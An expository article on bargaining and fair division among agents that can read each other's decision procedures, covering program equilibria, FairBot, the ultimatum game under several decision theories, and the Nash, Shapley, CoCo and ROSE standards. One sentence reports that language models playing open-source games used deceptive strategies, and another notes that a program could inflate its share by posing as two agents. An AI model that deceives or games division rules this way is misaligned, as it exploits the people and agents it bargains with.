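# Bargaining and fair division between agents who know each other's decision procedures

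## The problem: dividing a gain with someone who can read how you decide

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory about gains that two or more parties can make only by agreeing, and how they divide those gains. Fair division, a neighbouring field, asks which divisions are fair. The two fields overlap in an unusual way when each party can read the other's decision procedure, which is the whole process by which an agent turns its information into a choice, including its model of the situation and its beliefs. Computer programs that exchange source code before they act are the clearest example, and institutions with published rules come close. An agent with a readable procedure can show everyone in advance that it will refuse unfair offers. The central question is whether this commitment also removes the other side's incentive to misreport what it considers fair.

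Suppose a town has one used car for sale and one person who wants it. The car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the buyer. If they trade, they gain $3,000 between them whatever the price. This joint gain, compared with not trading, is called the surplus. The price determines only how they divide it. At $5,001, the seller gains $1 and the buyer gains $2,999; at $7,999, the gains are reversed. If they can't agree on a price, the seller keeps the car, the buyer keeps the money, and neither gains anything. Their payoffs in this case are called the disagreement point.

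One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is better for at least one party and worse for none. The outcomes that no other outcome dominates form the Pareto frontier, where one party can do better only if another does worse. Every price from $5,000 to $8,000 lies on the frontier, but failing to trade does not. Requiring efficiency therefore rules out walking away, but it doesn't determine which of these prices to choose.

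Dollars stand in here for utilities, the numbers game theorists use to represent preferences. Game theorists choose these numbers so that an agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which leaves the zero and the unit of the scale arbitrary. If we multiply all the buyer's utilities by ten and add seven, the buyer will still make the same choices, including choices between gambles. An analyst can therefore set both disagreement payoffs to zero without changing the problem. But "the buyer gained twice as much utility as the seller" is also meaningless without a common unit, so "split the gain equally" is harder to apply than it looks. In the money examples below, each party's utility increases linearly with dollars, so we can measure gains in dollars.

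The ultimatum game is the same problem without the car and the counteroffers. An experimenter puts up $10. One player, the proposer, offers a whole number of dollars to the other, the responder, and would keep the rest. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise both get nothing. They play once. A car buyer who credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300 is in effect offering the seller $1 out of $10, since the seller would get $300 of the $3,000 gain.

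A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The ultimatum game has many. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, analysed a version with a pie of 40 units, in which the proposer picks an offer from 1 to 40 and the responder picks the smallest offer she will take. Suppose her minimum is 30 and he offers 30. A lower offer would earn him nothing, and a higher one would leave him with less. She gains nothing by lowering a minimum he already meets. The same reasoning applies to every number from 1 to 40, so all forty matching pairs are Nash equilibria.

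Traditional theory then discards thirty-nine of them by requiring subgame perfection, which means that a strategy must be a best reply when the player acts, not only at the start of the game. Lecture notes from UC San Diego explain that a plan to refuse positive offers is a good idea only if it changes what the proposer does. Once he has made his offer, refusing it can only cost the responder money. The threat is therefore not credible, and the only pair left is an offer of 1 with a minimum of 1.

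That argument assumes that the responder makes a fresh decision when the offer arrives, and that the proposer knows this. A proposer who reads her procedure and finds a fixed rule that refuses anything under 30 has no reason to expect her to accept less.

### Acting on another agent's code

If my action depends on yours and yours depends on mine, our procedures may not determine what either of us does. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two retailers who both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. The paper's remedy is to let each commitment depend on the text of the other commitment and never on the resulting action. An advertisement must then name one definite price for every possible rival advertisement. A binding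 policy whose action depends on what the other party has committed to is called a conditional commitment.

In a program game, each player commits to a computer program that takes the text of the other players' programs as input and returns an action. The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the ordinary one-shot game both defect, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

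In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz let the two players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. This is possible because, as John von Neumann had observed, a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Comparing two files takes a finite number of steps and doesn't require running the other program, so there is no infinite regress. If both players submit this program, the texts match and each gets 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the texts differ and the other player's program defects. Neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium among programs a program equilibrium.

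This program's weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two economists, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee, each found the same solution in the 1980s, but LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory. The two programs would therefore defect against each other. A population of such programs would split into groups that cooperate internally but defect against other groups, even if the programs differed only in how they were written.

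Proof search removes this defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no opponent can exploit it. When FairBot plays against itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but Löb's theorem implies that it cooperates. The theorem says that if a suitable formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. The system can prove from FairBot's code that if S is provable, then S is true, because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of S. By the theorem, S therefore has a proof, so both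 searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The argument doesn't depend on how the code is written, so versions in different programming languages cooperate too. It also holds when proof length is limited, as long as the limit is generous. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the theory of such bounded programs computer-checked foundations in the proof assistant Lean.

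A program can also run its opponent, if it guards against two programs simulating each other for ever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) builds on an earlier program of Oesterheld's that cooperates unconditionally with some small probability and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, each simulation contains another, but every level has the same small chance of stopping, so the chain ends with probability 1. The innermost program cooperates, and each program above it copies that cooperation. This works even when proof is infeasible, as with a large neural network whose output nobody can derive from its weights.

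All of these constructions give each program complete access to the others, which real parties rarely have. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) name some approximations: climate bills that take effect depending on other countries' bills, and blockchain smart contracts that execute depending on other contracts. Language models can play the games directly. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had leading models submit programs against one another and found both cooperative and deceptive strategies.

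Cooperation by code-reading does not require an unorthodox theory of rational choice, though readers who come to this literature from the philosophy of decision often suppose it does. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay on AI and conflict, makes the point with McAfee's exact-copy program. A causal decision theorist, who chooses by the effects of the available acts, will defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if the only options are the two bare moves. If the same agent can submit a program that the other program will read, the submission has ordinary physical effects on what the other program does. Submitting the exact-copy program then has the best effects, at least against a player who has submitted the same one.

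### The ultimatum game under three decision theories

Decision theories disagree about the ultimatum game when the agents have not bound themselves beforehand. Under causal decision theory, the academic standard, a responder offered $1 compares the effects of accepting and refusing, and accepts because that leaves her a dollar richer. Under evidential decision theory, an agent prefers the act that would be the best news to learn of. The responder still accepts, because she has already seen the offer. Refusing can no longer be good news about what the proposer will do, and it is bad news about her own takings. A proposer who knows that he faces either kind of responder offers $1 and keeps $9.

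Logical decision theory is a younger family of theories, developed mostly by computer scientists. The agent treats its choice as the output of an algorithm and asks which output would lead to the best result, given that others may have computed the same output when predicting the agent. In the "updateless" versions, the agent evaluates whole policies, which specify a response to each possible offer, and keeps to a good policy whichever offer arrives. Such a responder takes into account that refusing $1 loses a dollar if that offer comes, but also that being disposed to refuse changes which offer comes.

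When a logical responder faces a causal or evidential proposer who can predict her perfectly, he works out her reply to every offer from $1 to $9. She has searched through her possible policies and found that none yields $10, but that refusing everything below $9 yields $9, because a proposer who foresees this policy does best by offering $9 and keeping the last dollar. He treats her policy as fixed, so he offers $9. When the roles are reversed, the logical proposer checks whether any offer would earn him $10, then whether any would earn him $9. He finds that the causal or evidential responder will accept $1 and offers it, so the logical agent gets $9 in either role.

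The responder's advantage depends on the proposer's ability to predict her. Without it, her refusals would not influence his offer and would only lose her money. Her advantage depends equally on his treating her policy as given while she does not treat his that way. This asymmetry disappears when two logical decision theorists meet. "Do what you would have committed yourself to do beforehand" is a poor summary of the theory, because if both followed that rule, the responder would accept nothing under $9, the proposer would offer nothing over $1, and both would get nothing. Neither has an evident way to commit first, because the order that matters is the order of reasoning, not of time.

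Giving way doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose both agents can rewrite their own code, and the responder turns herself into a machine that accepts only $9. The proposer sees this and offers $9, because she would reject anything else. His willingness to do so gives her a reason to rewrite herself that way. A proposer who wants to avoid this must be willing to let some deals fail. Nobody has derived a solution to the two-sided case from first principles. In the best-known informal proposal, the responder names a fair amount and refuses lower offers just often enough to make them unprofitable for the proposer. This rejection rule presupposes some view of what is fair.

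Causal decision theorists face the same difficulty as logical ones if they can bind themselves in time. A causal responder who can submit a readable program before the offer arrives has the same reason to submit "refuse anything under $9", and a causal proposer who can do the same has a reason to submit "offer $1 to everyone". The theories differ on whether a rational agent needs a commitment device to hold to such a policy. Once both sides have the device, or can do without it, they face the same contest, which is called a commitment race when timing matters.

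### What readable procedures can enforce

Tennenholtz proved that when agents can read each other's programs, the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. A set of payoffs is feasible if some combination of strategies produces it, and individually rational if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most they can secure when the others try to keep their payoff as low as possible. In the ultimatum game, the responder can hold the proposer to nothing by refusing every offer, and the proposer can hold the responder to the smallest offer the rules permit.

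The proof extends the exact-copy program. The target can be any feasible and individually rational outcome. Every player submits the same program, which lists each player's part in the target and, for each player, the strategies the others would use to hold that player to the minimax payoff. The program compares the other players' texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its part in the target; if one player's text differs, it plays its part in punishing that player. A player who deviates therefore gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no more than the target offered. Results of this kind are called folk theorems, after a result on repeated games that circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. Punishment in a repeated game comes in later rounds, but a program game needs only one round because the deviation is visible in the text.

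Tennenholtz's players randomise independently, which limits the payoffs they can reach. Kalai and colleagues show this with a game they call fight-or-relinquish. If both players fight, each gets 2. If one fights and the other relinquishes, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. The obvious fair arrangement is to toss a coin for the 10, which gives each player 5 on average. Players who randomise independently will sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish, so their best equal payoff is 3⅛ each on average, when each relinquishes with probability ⅜.

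The solution is a lottery that neither player can rig. Each player's commitment has three parts: a joint plan, which may call for randomising; a number between 0 and 1; and a fallback strategy. If both name the same plan, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum as the random draw for the plan. If one player picks a number uniformly at random, the draw is uniform whatever number the other picks, so the other cannot gain by choosing a particular number. If the plans differ, each player uses the fallback, which in equilibrium is the strategy that holds the opponent to the minimax payoff. With this device, Kalai and colleagues obtained every individually rational payoff that any joint plan can produce in any finite two-player game, while leaving each player free to make no commitment.

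When two people have $10 to divide, their programs can enforce a split of nine to one, one to nine, or anything between. Gale and colleagues' count of forty equilibria had already shown that such splits are stable in the weak sense. Readable and binding procedures restore the thirty-nine that subgame perfection had discarded, because a threat written into submitted code no longer depends on what the responder wants to do when the offer arrives. But being able to enforce nearly any split that beats disagreement doesn't help the players choose one, and it can even make failing to choose worse. In fight-or-relinquish, suppose one player names the coin toss and the other names a lottery that favours her 60 to 40. Both plans are efficient and both beat fighting, but they don't match, so the fallbacks apply, both players fight, and each gets 2.

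Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. They picture a seller and a buyer in an estate agent's office stocked with perhaps infinitely many contracts, where the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. It is hard to see how the two would manage this without communicating. Kalai and colleagues think they are fairly likely to succeed if they can talk first, as people in such offices generally do. But that is an observation about people, who have shared customs, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the same of two arbitrary programs.

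### Why the prisoner's dilemma is easier

The prisoner's dilemma obscures the problem of how to divide a gain, because mutual cooperation is the only one of its four outcomes that is better for both players than mutual defection. Two agents who can verify each other's conduct therefore have one obvious thing to aim for. FairBot can look for a proof that "the opponent cooperates" without anyone having to specify which kind of cooperation is meant. The essay on AI and conflict calls cases like this collective action problems, in which everyone agrees on the better outcome and lacks only the means to hold each other to it. In bargaining problems, by contrast, the parties want different points on the Pareto frontier. Examples include the ultimatum game and Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve.

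Even the prisoner's dilemma becomes a bargaining problem once agents can randomise. With the payoffs given earlier, a program could offer to cooperate two times in three with an opponent who always cooperates, and to defect against everyone else. An opponent who accepts expects 4/3, which beats the 1 from mutual defection, and the programmer expects 7/3. Like mutual cooperation, this arrangement lies on the Pareto frontier, and the folk theorem covers it. Mutual cooperation looks like the natural target because it is symmetric and because the usual presentation allows only two moves. Barasz and colleagues note among their open problems that programs like FairBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining game, and that the theory behind these programs gives no insight into how to resolve it.

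DiGiovanni and colleagues show how bargaining can fail even when each side's program can read the other's code. Two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting in one of three time slots. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and nobody gets anything. A blunt program always names its owner's favourite slot. A crafty program does the same, except against a blunt program, where it names the other person's favourite instead. Suppose each person thinks the other will probably submit the crafty program. The best response is the blunt program, so both submit it and the meeting never happens. The programs could read each other, but the people had to choose them based only on their beliefs, and both chose a program that ignores what it reads.

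The two people had no shared reason to prefer one efficient slot to the other. A fairness standard supplies that kind of reason. It is an agent's rule or judgement about what split of a given surplus is fair, and a party's fair share is the part the standard assigns to that party. If the car's owner and its buyer both think a surplus should be split in half, they can both write programs that settle at $6,500, and they no longer need to consider other prices. But the buyer may sincerely think that $6,000 is fair. Or he may agree with the owner that $6,500 is fair and say $6,000 anyway. That would be a skewed claim, which is a stated standard that favours the speaker more than the speaker's real judgement does.

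## Choosing a standard of fair division

An equal split of the surplus seems natural for the car, where each party's utility is linear in dollars, but less natural when the parties value money differently. Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 to divide, and neither gets anything unless they agree. Alice's utility is the number of dollars she receives, x, and Bob's is the square root of the number he receives, √(100 − x), so his first few dollars matter far more to him than his last few. Even though both know all of this and neither is lying, Alice's fair share is $50, $61.80 or $66.67, depending on which of three respectable standards they apply.

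### Dividing $100 in three ways

Dividing the money equally gives each of them $50, whatever their utilities. Nobody needs to know how much Bob values money to apply this standard. The usual objection is that people care about money for what it does for them, so dollars may be the wrong thing to equalise.

The obvious repair is to equalise gains in utility. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes one such solution, called egalitarian, which maximises the smaller of the two parties' gains. Here the gains are equal when x = √(100 − x), which gives Alice $9.51 and Bob $90.49. But the unit of Bob's utility is arbitrary. If we multiply all his utilities by ten, the equation becomes x = 10√(100 − x) and Alice's share rises to $61.80. To use this standard, the parties need an outside reason for counting one unit of Alice's utility as equal to one of Bob's,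 which two strangers may not have.

John Nash got round the difficulty in 1950 by multiplying the gains instead of comparing them. His bargaining solution, meaning a formula that picks one outcome from the feasible payoffs and the disagreement point, selects the outcome that maximises

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where u_A and u_B are the parties' utilities from the deal and d_A and d_B are their disagreement payoffs. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the same outcome on top.

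In the example both disagreement payoffs are zero, so the Nash solution maximises x√(100 − x), where x is the number of dollars Alice gets. Starting from an even split, moving a dollar to Alice raises her gain by about 2% and lowers Bob's by only about 1%, because a square root shrinks half as fast, in percentage terms, as the number under it. The product therefore goes up. Further moves stop helping when the two percentages match, at 1/x = 1/(2(100 − x)), which gives x ≈ 66.67. Alice gets two thirds of the money because Bob's utility, unlike hers, rises more slowly as he gets more money. This will seem backwards to anyone who thinks that a person in greater need of the first dollars should get more of them.

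Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. It picks the point on the Pareto frontier where each party gains the same fraction of the most they could have gained without pushing the other below the disagreement point. Alice's best outcome is worth 100 to her and Bob's is worth 10 to him, so if Alice gets x dollars, the condition is x/100 = √(100 − x)/10. Writing a for x/100 turns this into a = √(1 − a), or a² + a − 1 = 0, whose positive root is about 0.618. Alice gets $61.80 and Bob gets $38.20, which gives each of them 61.8% of the utility they would have had from the whole $100.

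These two formulas share three axioms. The chosen outcome must be Pareto-efficient, it must not change when a party's utility is rescaled, and it must give both parties the same utility if the problem looks the same from both sides. Nash added independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the choice to stay the same if we delete other options but keep the chosen one and the disagreement point. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this axiom with monotonicity. Roughly, if new options let Bob have at least as much as before at every level of utility for Alice, then Bob must not end up with less. Each set of four axioms determines a unique formula.

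A small change to the example shows why the fourth axiom matters. Suppose a rule now forbids Alice to take more than $70. Under Nash's solution she still gets $66.67, since the ban removes only divisions that the parties weren't going to choose. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, her best outcome has fallen from 100 to 70, the condition becomes x/70 = √(100 − x)/10, and her share drops to $49.66. If extreme demands are bargaining chips, which each side gives up in exchange for the other's, then Alice has lost some chips and should get less. If the parties are looking for the arrangement that works best, as the designer of a file-sharing protocol might be, losing an inferior arrangement is no reason to change anything.

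Nash's formula can also give an awkward result. Suppose both disagreement payoffs are 0, both best outcomes are 1, and the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0), with Alice's utility first. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky both pick the corner at (0.75, 0.75). If new options expand the frontier to a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7), Bob can get more than before at every positive level of utility for Alice. Yet Nash's solution moves to (1, 0.7), which lowers Bob's utility from 0.75 to 0.7. Kalai–Smorodinsky moves to about (0.77, 0.77), so both gain.

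So Alice can defend $66.67 and Bob can defend $50 in good faith, but bad-faith arguments would look much the same. Nalebuff (2019) notes that negotiators can judge a split by what each side gains or by what each side gives up relative to its ideal outcome, and that when the two perspectives disagree, each side picks the one that favours it. He faced this conflict when negotiating with a partner 2,000 times the size of his own side. The partner could buy ingredients so much more cheaply that a deal would save $5 million, and they had to decide who should get the saving.

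### When one party works harder

All of this took the $100 as given, but more often the parties have to produce the gain, and the work may fall unevenly. *Planecrash*, a serial novel co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory, includes such a case. Two children in an imagined society have to solve a puzzle at two stations at once. When they finish, one child sets a dial from 0 to 12 to propose a division of twelve sweets, called jellychips. If the other child presses a button to accept, the machine pays out the jellychips in that division. Sometimes one station is much harder than the other. The children agree that whoever worked harder should get more, but don't know how much more. One of them proposes that each rate their own effort from 0 to 12, and that they divide the jellychips in the ratio of their ratings.

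Suppose it takes three jellychips to make up for the effort of the child who worked harder, and one to make up for the other child's. The children's rule gives the harder worker nine of the twelve jellychips and the other child three, which leaves them ahead by six and two after subtracting effort. An even split gives each child six, which leaves them ahead by three and five. Dividing the surplus equally means first making up for both children's effort, which takes four jellychips, and then halving the remaining eight. The children get seven and five, and both come out four ahead.

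Oddly, the proportional rule would still give the children nine and three jellychips if their efforts had been worth only 0.03 and 0.01, even though both had done almost no work. Compensating each child for effort and splitting the rest evenly would give them almost exactly six each. But this rule, like the children's own, depends on them reporting their effort honestly. Adults in the novel, who come from a less trusting society, ignore effort and always split evenly. That is defensible for people who will meet often, because differences in effort should roughly cancel over time, nobody gains by exaggerating, and nobody has to measure anything.

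The division also depends on when the children apply the standard. By the time a child sets the dial, they have already spent their effort, so failing to agree would leave them at −3 and −1. All twelve jellychips then count as surplus over the disagreement point, and halving them gives each child six. If the children apply the same standard before they start, it gives them seven and five. A party that expects to put in more effort should therefore settle the division, or at least the date from which effort counts, before starting work.

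### Several contributors: the Shapley value

With two parties, "what they gain together" is a single number. With three or more, every subgroup could have produced something by itself, and a fair division arguably should reflect that. Lloyd Shapley's answer was to imagine the parties joining the group one at a time in a random order, to credit each with the amount by which the total rises on joining, and to average over all possible orders. If v(S) is what a group S can produce and there are n parties, party i gets

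φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of parties in S.

*some dath ilani are more Chaotic than others, but*, a thread of *Planecrash*, contains a worked example. Three people hold tokens marked 2, 3 and 5, and any group that pools its tokens receives as many jellychips as the product of their numbers. All three together get 30. A student first tries to find the fair share of the 5 by averaging the totals of the groups that contain it, but the shares she gets this way add up to more than 30. A classmate corrects her by averaging how much the 5 adds to the total across the six orders in which the three people could join the group. In two orders the 5 comes first and adds 5. In one it comes second, after the 2, and adds 8 by raising the total from 2 to 10. In another it comes second, after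 the 3, and adds 12. In the last two it comes third and adds 24 by raising the total from 6 to 30. These increases sum to 78, so the fair share of the 5 is the average, 13. The same method gives 7 for the 2 and 10 for the 3.

Only this formula meets all four of the following requirements. The shares add up to the whole. Parties who contribute identically get identical shares. A party who never adds anything gets nothing. If the same parties play two games, each party's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the separate games. An even split of the 30 would fail the third requirement because it would give a share to a party who added nothing.

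For two parties, the formula gives each what they could have made alone plus half of the surplus. That comes to $6,500 for the car and seven and five jellychips for the puzzle. The formula assumes, as those examples do, that money or jellychips measure everyone's gains and can pass freely between the parties.

The Shapley value is also linked to a much older procedure, in which one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. In *Divide-and-Choose Games and the Shapley Value*, Van Essen and Wooders (2026) consider several people who value one indivisible item differently, where whoever receives it compensates the others. They prove that Shapley values for this problem are equivalent to a many-player version of divide-and-choose, so a designer can aim for the Shapley value through a procedure people already recognise as fair.

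The Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could arrive, has a weakness when it is unclear who counts as a party. Suppose each worker in a factory produces one unit, but only if the owner takes part. With one owner and ten workers, each worker arrives after the owner in half of the orders and so gets half a unit, which leaves the owner 5 of the 10 units. If two people own the factory and both must take part, a worker adds a unit only by arriving after both, which happens in a third of the orders. The owners' joint share then rises to 6⅔, although the factory produces no more than before. An agent could therefore gain by presenting itself as two indispensable agents, and programs can easily copy themselves.

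### Payments, threats and the CoCo value

The standards so far take the disagreement point as fixed. Often, though, each side can choose what to do if talks fail, and can choose it partly to frighten the other. Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog sellers. The beach has 200 customers and the airport 80. Seller 1 makes $3 per customer and seller 2 makes $1, and if they choose the same place they share its customers equally. Each earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there, and seller 1 earns $300 and seller 2 earns $100. Their combined earnings would be highest, at $680, with seller 1 at the beach and seller 2 at the airport, but seller 2 would then make only $80.

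If the sellers can't pay each other, Nash's solution has them toss a coin for the beach, which gives them $420 and $140 on average. If they can, Kalai and Kalai propose the cooperative-competitive or CoCo value. They split every two-player game into two parts:

(u₁, u₂) = ((u₁ + u₂)/2, (u₁ + u₂)/2) + ((u₁ − u₂)/2, (u₂ − u₁)/2).

In the first part, each player's payoff is half the total profit, so they should make the total as large as possible, which gives $340 each. The second part is a zero-sum game over half the difference between their profits. Its solution is for both to go to the beach, which gives seller 1 a payoff of $100 and seller 2 a payoff of -$100. Adding the parts gives $440 and $240. To reach these amounts, seller 1 takes the beach, earns $600 and pays seller 2 $160 to work at the airport. The zero-sum game is used only to calculate the payment and is not actually played.

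*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that the CoCo value is the only solution with five properties. It maximises the total. A player whose payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome gets the higher value. A fixed bonus to one player raises that player's value by the same amount. Adding a strategy that only mixes existing ones changes nothing. Gaining a new strategy never lowers a player's value. The CoCo value also has wide support among older theories, since the paper finds that all the major solutions in which players choose their own threats coincide once payments are possible. For more than two players, *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a simple formula and a short list of axioms for a value that matches CoCo when there are two.

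The trouble with CoCo is its zero-sum part, which counts hurting the other player as much as helping oneself. Suppose Bob owns a field beside Alice's guesthouse. If he holds a concert there, he earns $300, and she has no guests and earns nothing. If he keeps the field quiet, he earns $100 from grazing and she earns $500. Alice's only decision is whether to pay him. Quiet gives the higher total, $600 against $300, and CoCo starts by assigning each of them half of that $600. It then adjusts for the zero-sum game, where Bob's best move is the concert because it puts him $300 ahead of Alice. CoCo moves half of that lead, $150, from her share to his. Bob ends up with $450 and Alice with $150, so she pays him $350 to keep the field quiet.

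Now Bob buys a siren. Sounding it would cost him nothing and would cost Alice $1,000 in refunds, whatever else he did with the field. His best threat is the concert with the siren, which puts him ahead by $650. CoCo now gives him $950 and leaves Alice $350 worse off than if she had no guesthouse. He has gained $500 from a siren that nobody has any use for. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor explains that, under CoCo, an option is generally worth $500 to you if you don't care about it and the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid it. If everyone divided gains by this standard, everyone would have a reason to find more harmful ways to threaten others.

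Diffractor traces the fault to the axiom that new strategies never lower a player's value. In Chicken, a driver whose car came without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If that driver gets a wheel, the opponent can fairly ask that they take turns going straight, so the extra option leaves the driver worse off. Likewise, Alice might pay a great deal to someone forced by bad luck to sound a siren, but that doesn't mean she should pay someone who could leave it off.

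A natural remedy is to allow only fallbacks that each side would really choose if talks failed, and to split the surplus equally from there. Diffractor suggests using a correlated equilibrium as the fallback, which is like a Nash equilibrium except that the players can follow a shared random signal. A game usually has many of these, with no principled way to choose among them. The remedy also makes the payment too sensitive to small changes in preferences. If sounding the siren costs Bob a cent, he would leave it off if talks failed, and Alice pays him $350, but if he enjoys it by a cent, he would sound it, and the payment rises to $850.

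One reader's reply to Diffractor challenges the starting point, arguing that an updateless agent may well adopt a policy of carrying out a costly threat when bargaining fails, in which case CoCo's hostile fallback isn't far-fetched. The reader suggests using whatever really happens after a breakdown as the fallback, but concedes that nobody observes the breakdowns that agreement prevents.

### The ROSE value

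Diffractor later proposed another standard, the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. When only Bob can act, it reduces to Alice paying him just enough to leave him as well off as his favourite option would, and keeping the rest. Without the siren, Bob's favourite option is the concert, worth $300 to him, so Alice pays him $200 for quiet and each ends with $300. Adding the siren doesn't change this result, because it doesn't make any option better for Bob.

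Diffractor argues that no other division will do in this one-sided case, and the argument works for the field. It starts with a game in which Bob can choose only between quiet and an invented option worth $300 to each of them. Bob can secure $300 for himself, Alice gets at least $300 whatever he does, and the total can't exceed $600, so each must get $300. The next step gives Bob buttons that destroy any amount of his or Alice's money, usable with either option. If threats to destroy money must not benefit the person making them, the division stays the same. Adding the concert changes nothing, because it has the same effect as the invented option with $300 of Alice's money destroyed. Removing the buttons and the invented option then leaves the original game. Bob has lost options, so he shouldn't gain, but he can still get $300 from the concert, so he can't lose. Efficiency gives Alice the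 remaining $300.

When both parties can act, the order of commitment matters, so the ROSE value averages over the two orders. The party with the initiative commits to a strategy, assumes that the other will simply do what is best for itself, and pays it the minimum needed to maximise the total instead. Call the most that Alice can extract in this way s_A, and define s_B likewise. The other party then offers to match that amount in exchange for moving to the best joint plan, and keeps whatever is left. If T is the largest possible total, Alice's value is

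T/2 + (s_A − s_B)/2.

CoCo uses the same formula but replaces (s_A − s_B)/2 with the solution of the zero-sum game. For the hot-dog sellers, seller 1 can extract $580 and seller 2 can extract $140, so the ROSE value gives them $560 and $120. Seller 2 gets half as much as under CoCo, even though the only threat either seller has made is to work at the better spot.

This can seem harsh on people who have already done their part. If a baker has finished a loaf and has no other buyer, he can only throw it away. If he alone decides whether to hand it over and the customer can only pay, she owes him about a cent. He should have asked for a promise of payment before baking, as in the children's puzzle. If the sale needs both parties' consent, the ROSE value falls halfway between their limits, as an equal split does. The result therefore depends heavily on how one describes the game.

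Diffractor concedes that the protection covers only unconditional threats, which do the same damage whatever the victim does. Suppose Bob has no siren, but Alice can now close the only road to the field on concert days, at no cost to herself. Closing it makes the concert worthless to Bob but doesn't change the value of quiet. If Alice has the initiative, she can close the road and leave Bob with only his $100 from grazing, so s_A rises from $300 to $500.

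| Situation | CoCo: Alice | CoCo: Bob | ROSE: Alice | ROSE: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field alone | $150 | $450 | $300 | $300 |
| Bob has the siren | −$350 | $950 | $300 | $300 |
| Alice can close the road | $300 | $300 | $400 | $200 |

Under the ROSE value, Alice gains $100 from her power to spoil Bob's concert by closing the road. Her gain is limited because Bob can always choose quiet. She would still get $400 if closing the road cost him a million dollars instead of his $300 of takings. She may also be defending her guesthouse rather than threatening Bob, in which case a standard that ignored her power to close the road would be unfair to her. Diffractor hasn't found a clear way to distinguish a conditional threat from a conditional favour.

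Without side payments, the ROSE value becomes a condition on points of the frontier. The slope of the frontier at a point sets a local exchange rate between the parties' utilities, and the point qualifies if, at that rate, both parties have given up the same amount relative to their best outcomes. For the original $100 this means (100 − x)/(2√(100 − x)) = 10 − √(100 − x), so Alice gets $55.56. The disagreement point enters only by limiting how much each side could demand before the other walked away. Suppose failure to agree would now leave Bob with a utility of −5 instead of 0, perhaps because someone will punish him for it. The most that Alice could demand is still the whole $100, so her share doesn't move:

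| Standard | Alice's share | Alice's share if failure is worse for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Equal money | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| ROSE | $55.56 | $55.56 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $61.80 | $69.91 |
| Nash | $66.67 | $81.14 |

Some games have several ROSE points. The kinked frontier used earlier, from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0), has one at the corner and others at about (0.5, 0.83) and (0.83, 0.5). Every ROSE point is at least as good for both parties as tossing a coin for who gets their favourite outcome, which here would give each 0.5 on average. This narrows the dispute, but the parties would still have to bargain over which point to use. Diffractor has also not proved that general games without payments always have a ROSE point. Still, ROSE is the only one of these standards designed to withstand threats in games where both sides can act.

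### What each standard requires, and how to choose

The standards differ considerably in what one party must find out about the other. Equal money requires only the sum and, where the parties have done work, their costs. The Shapley value requires the output of every possible group, which means seven numbers for three parties and 4,095 for twelve. For Nash's solution, each side needs the other's disagreement payoff and the shape of its utility function, though checking a proposed split requires only how much each party gains there and how fast that gain changes with another dollar. Kalai–Smorodinsky also depends on the value of two extreme outcomes that neither party expects to reach. CoCo and the two-player ROSE value with payments both require the money value of every combination of actions, including hostile ones that nobody intends to take.

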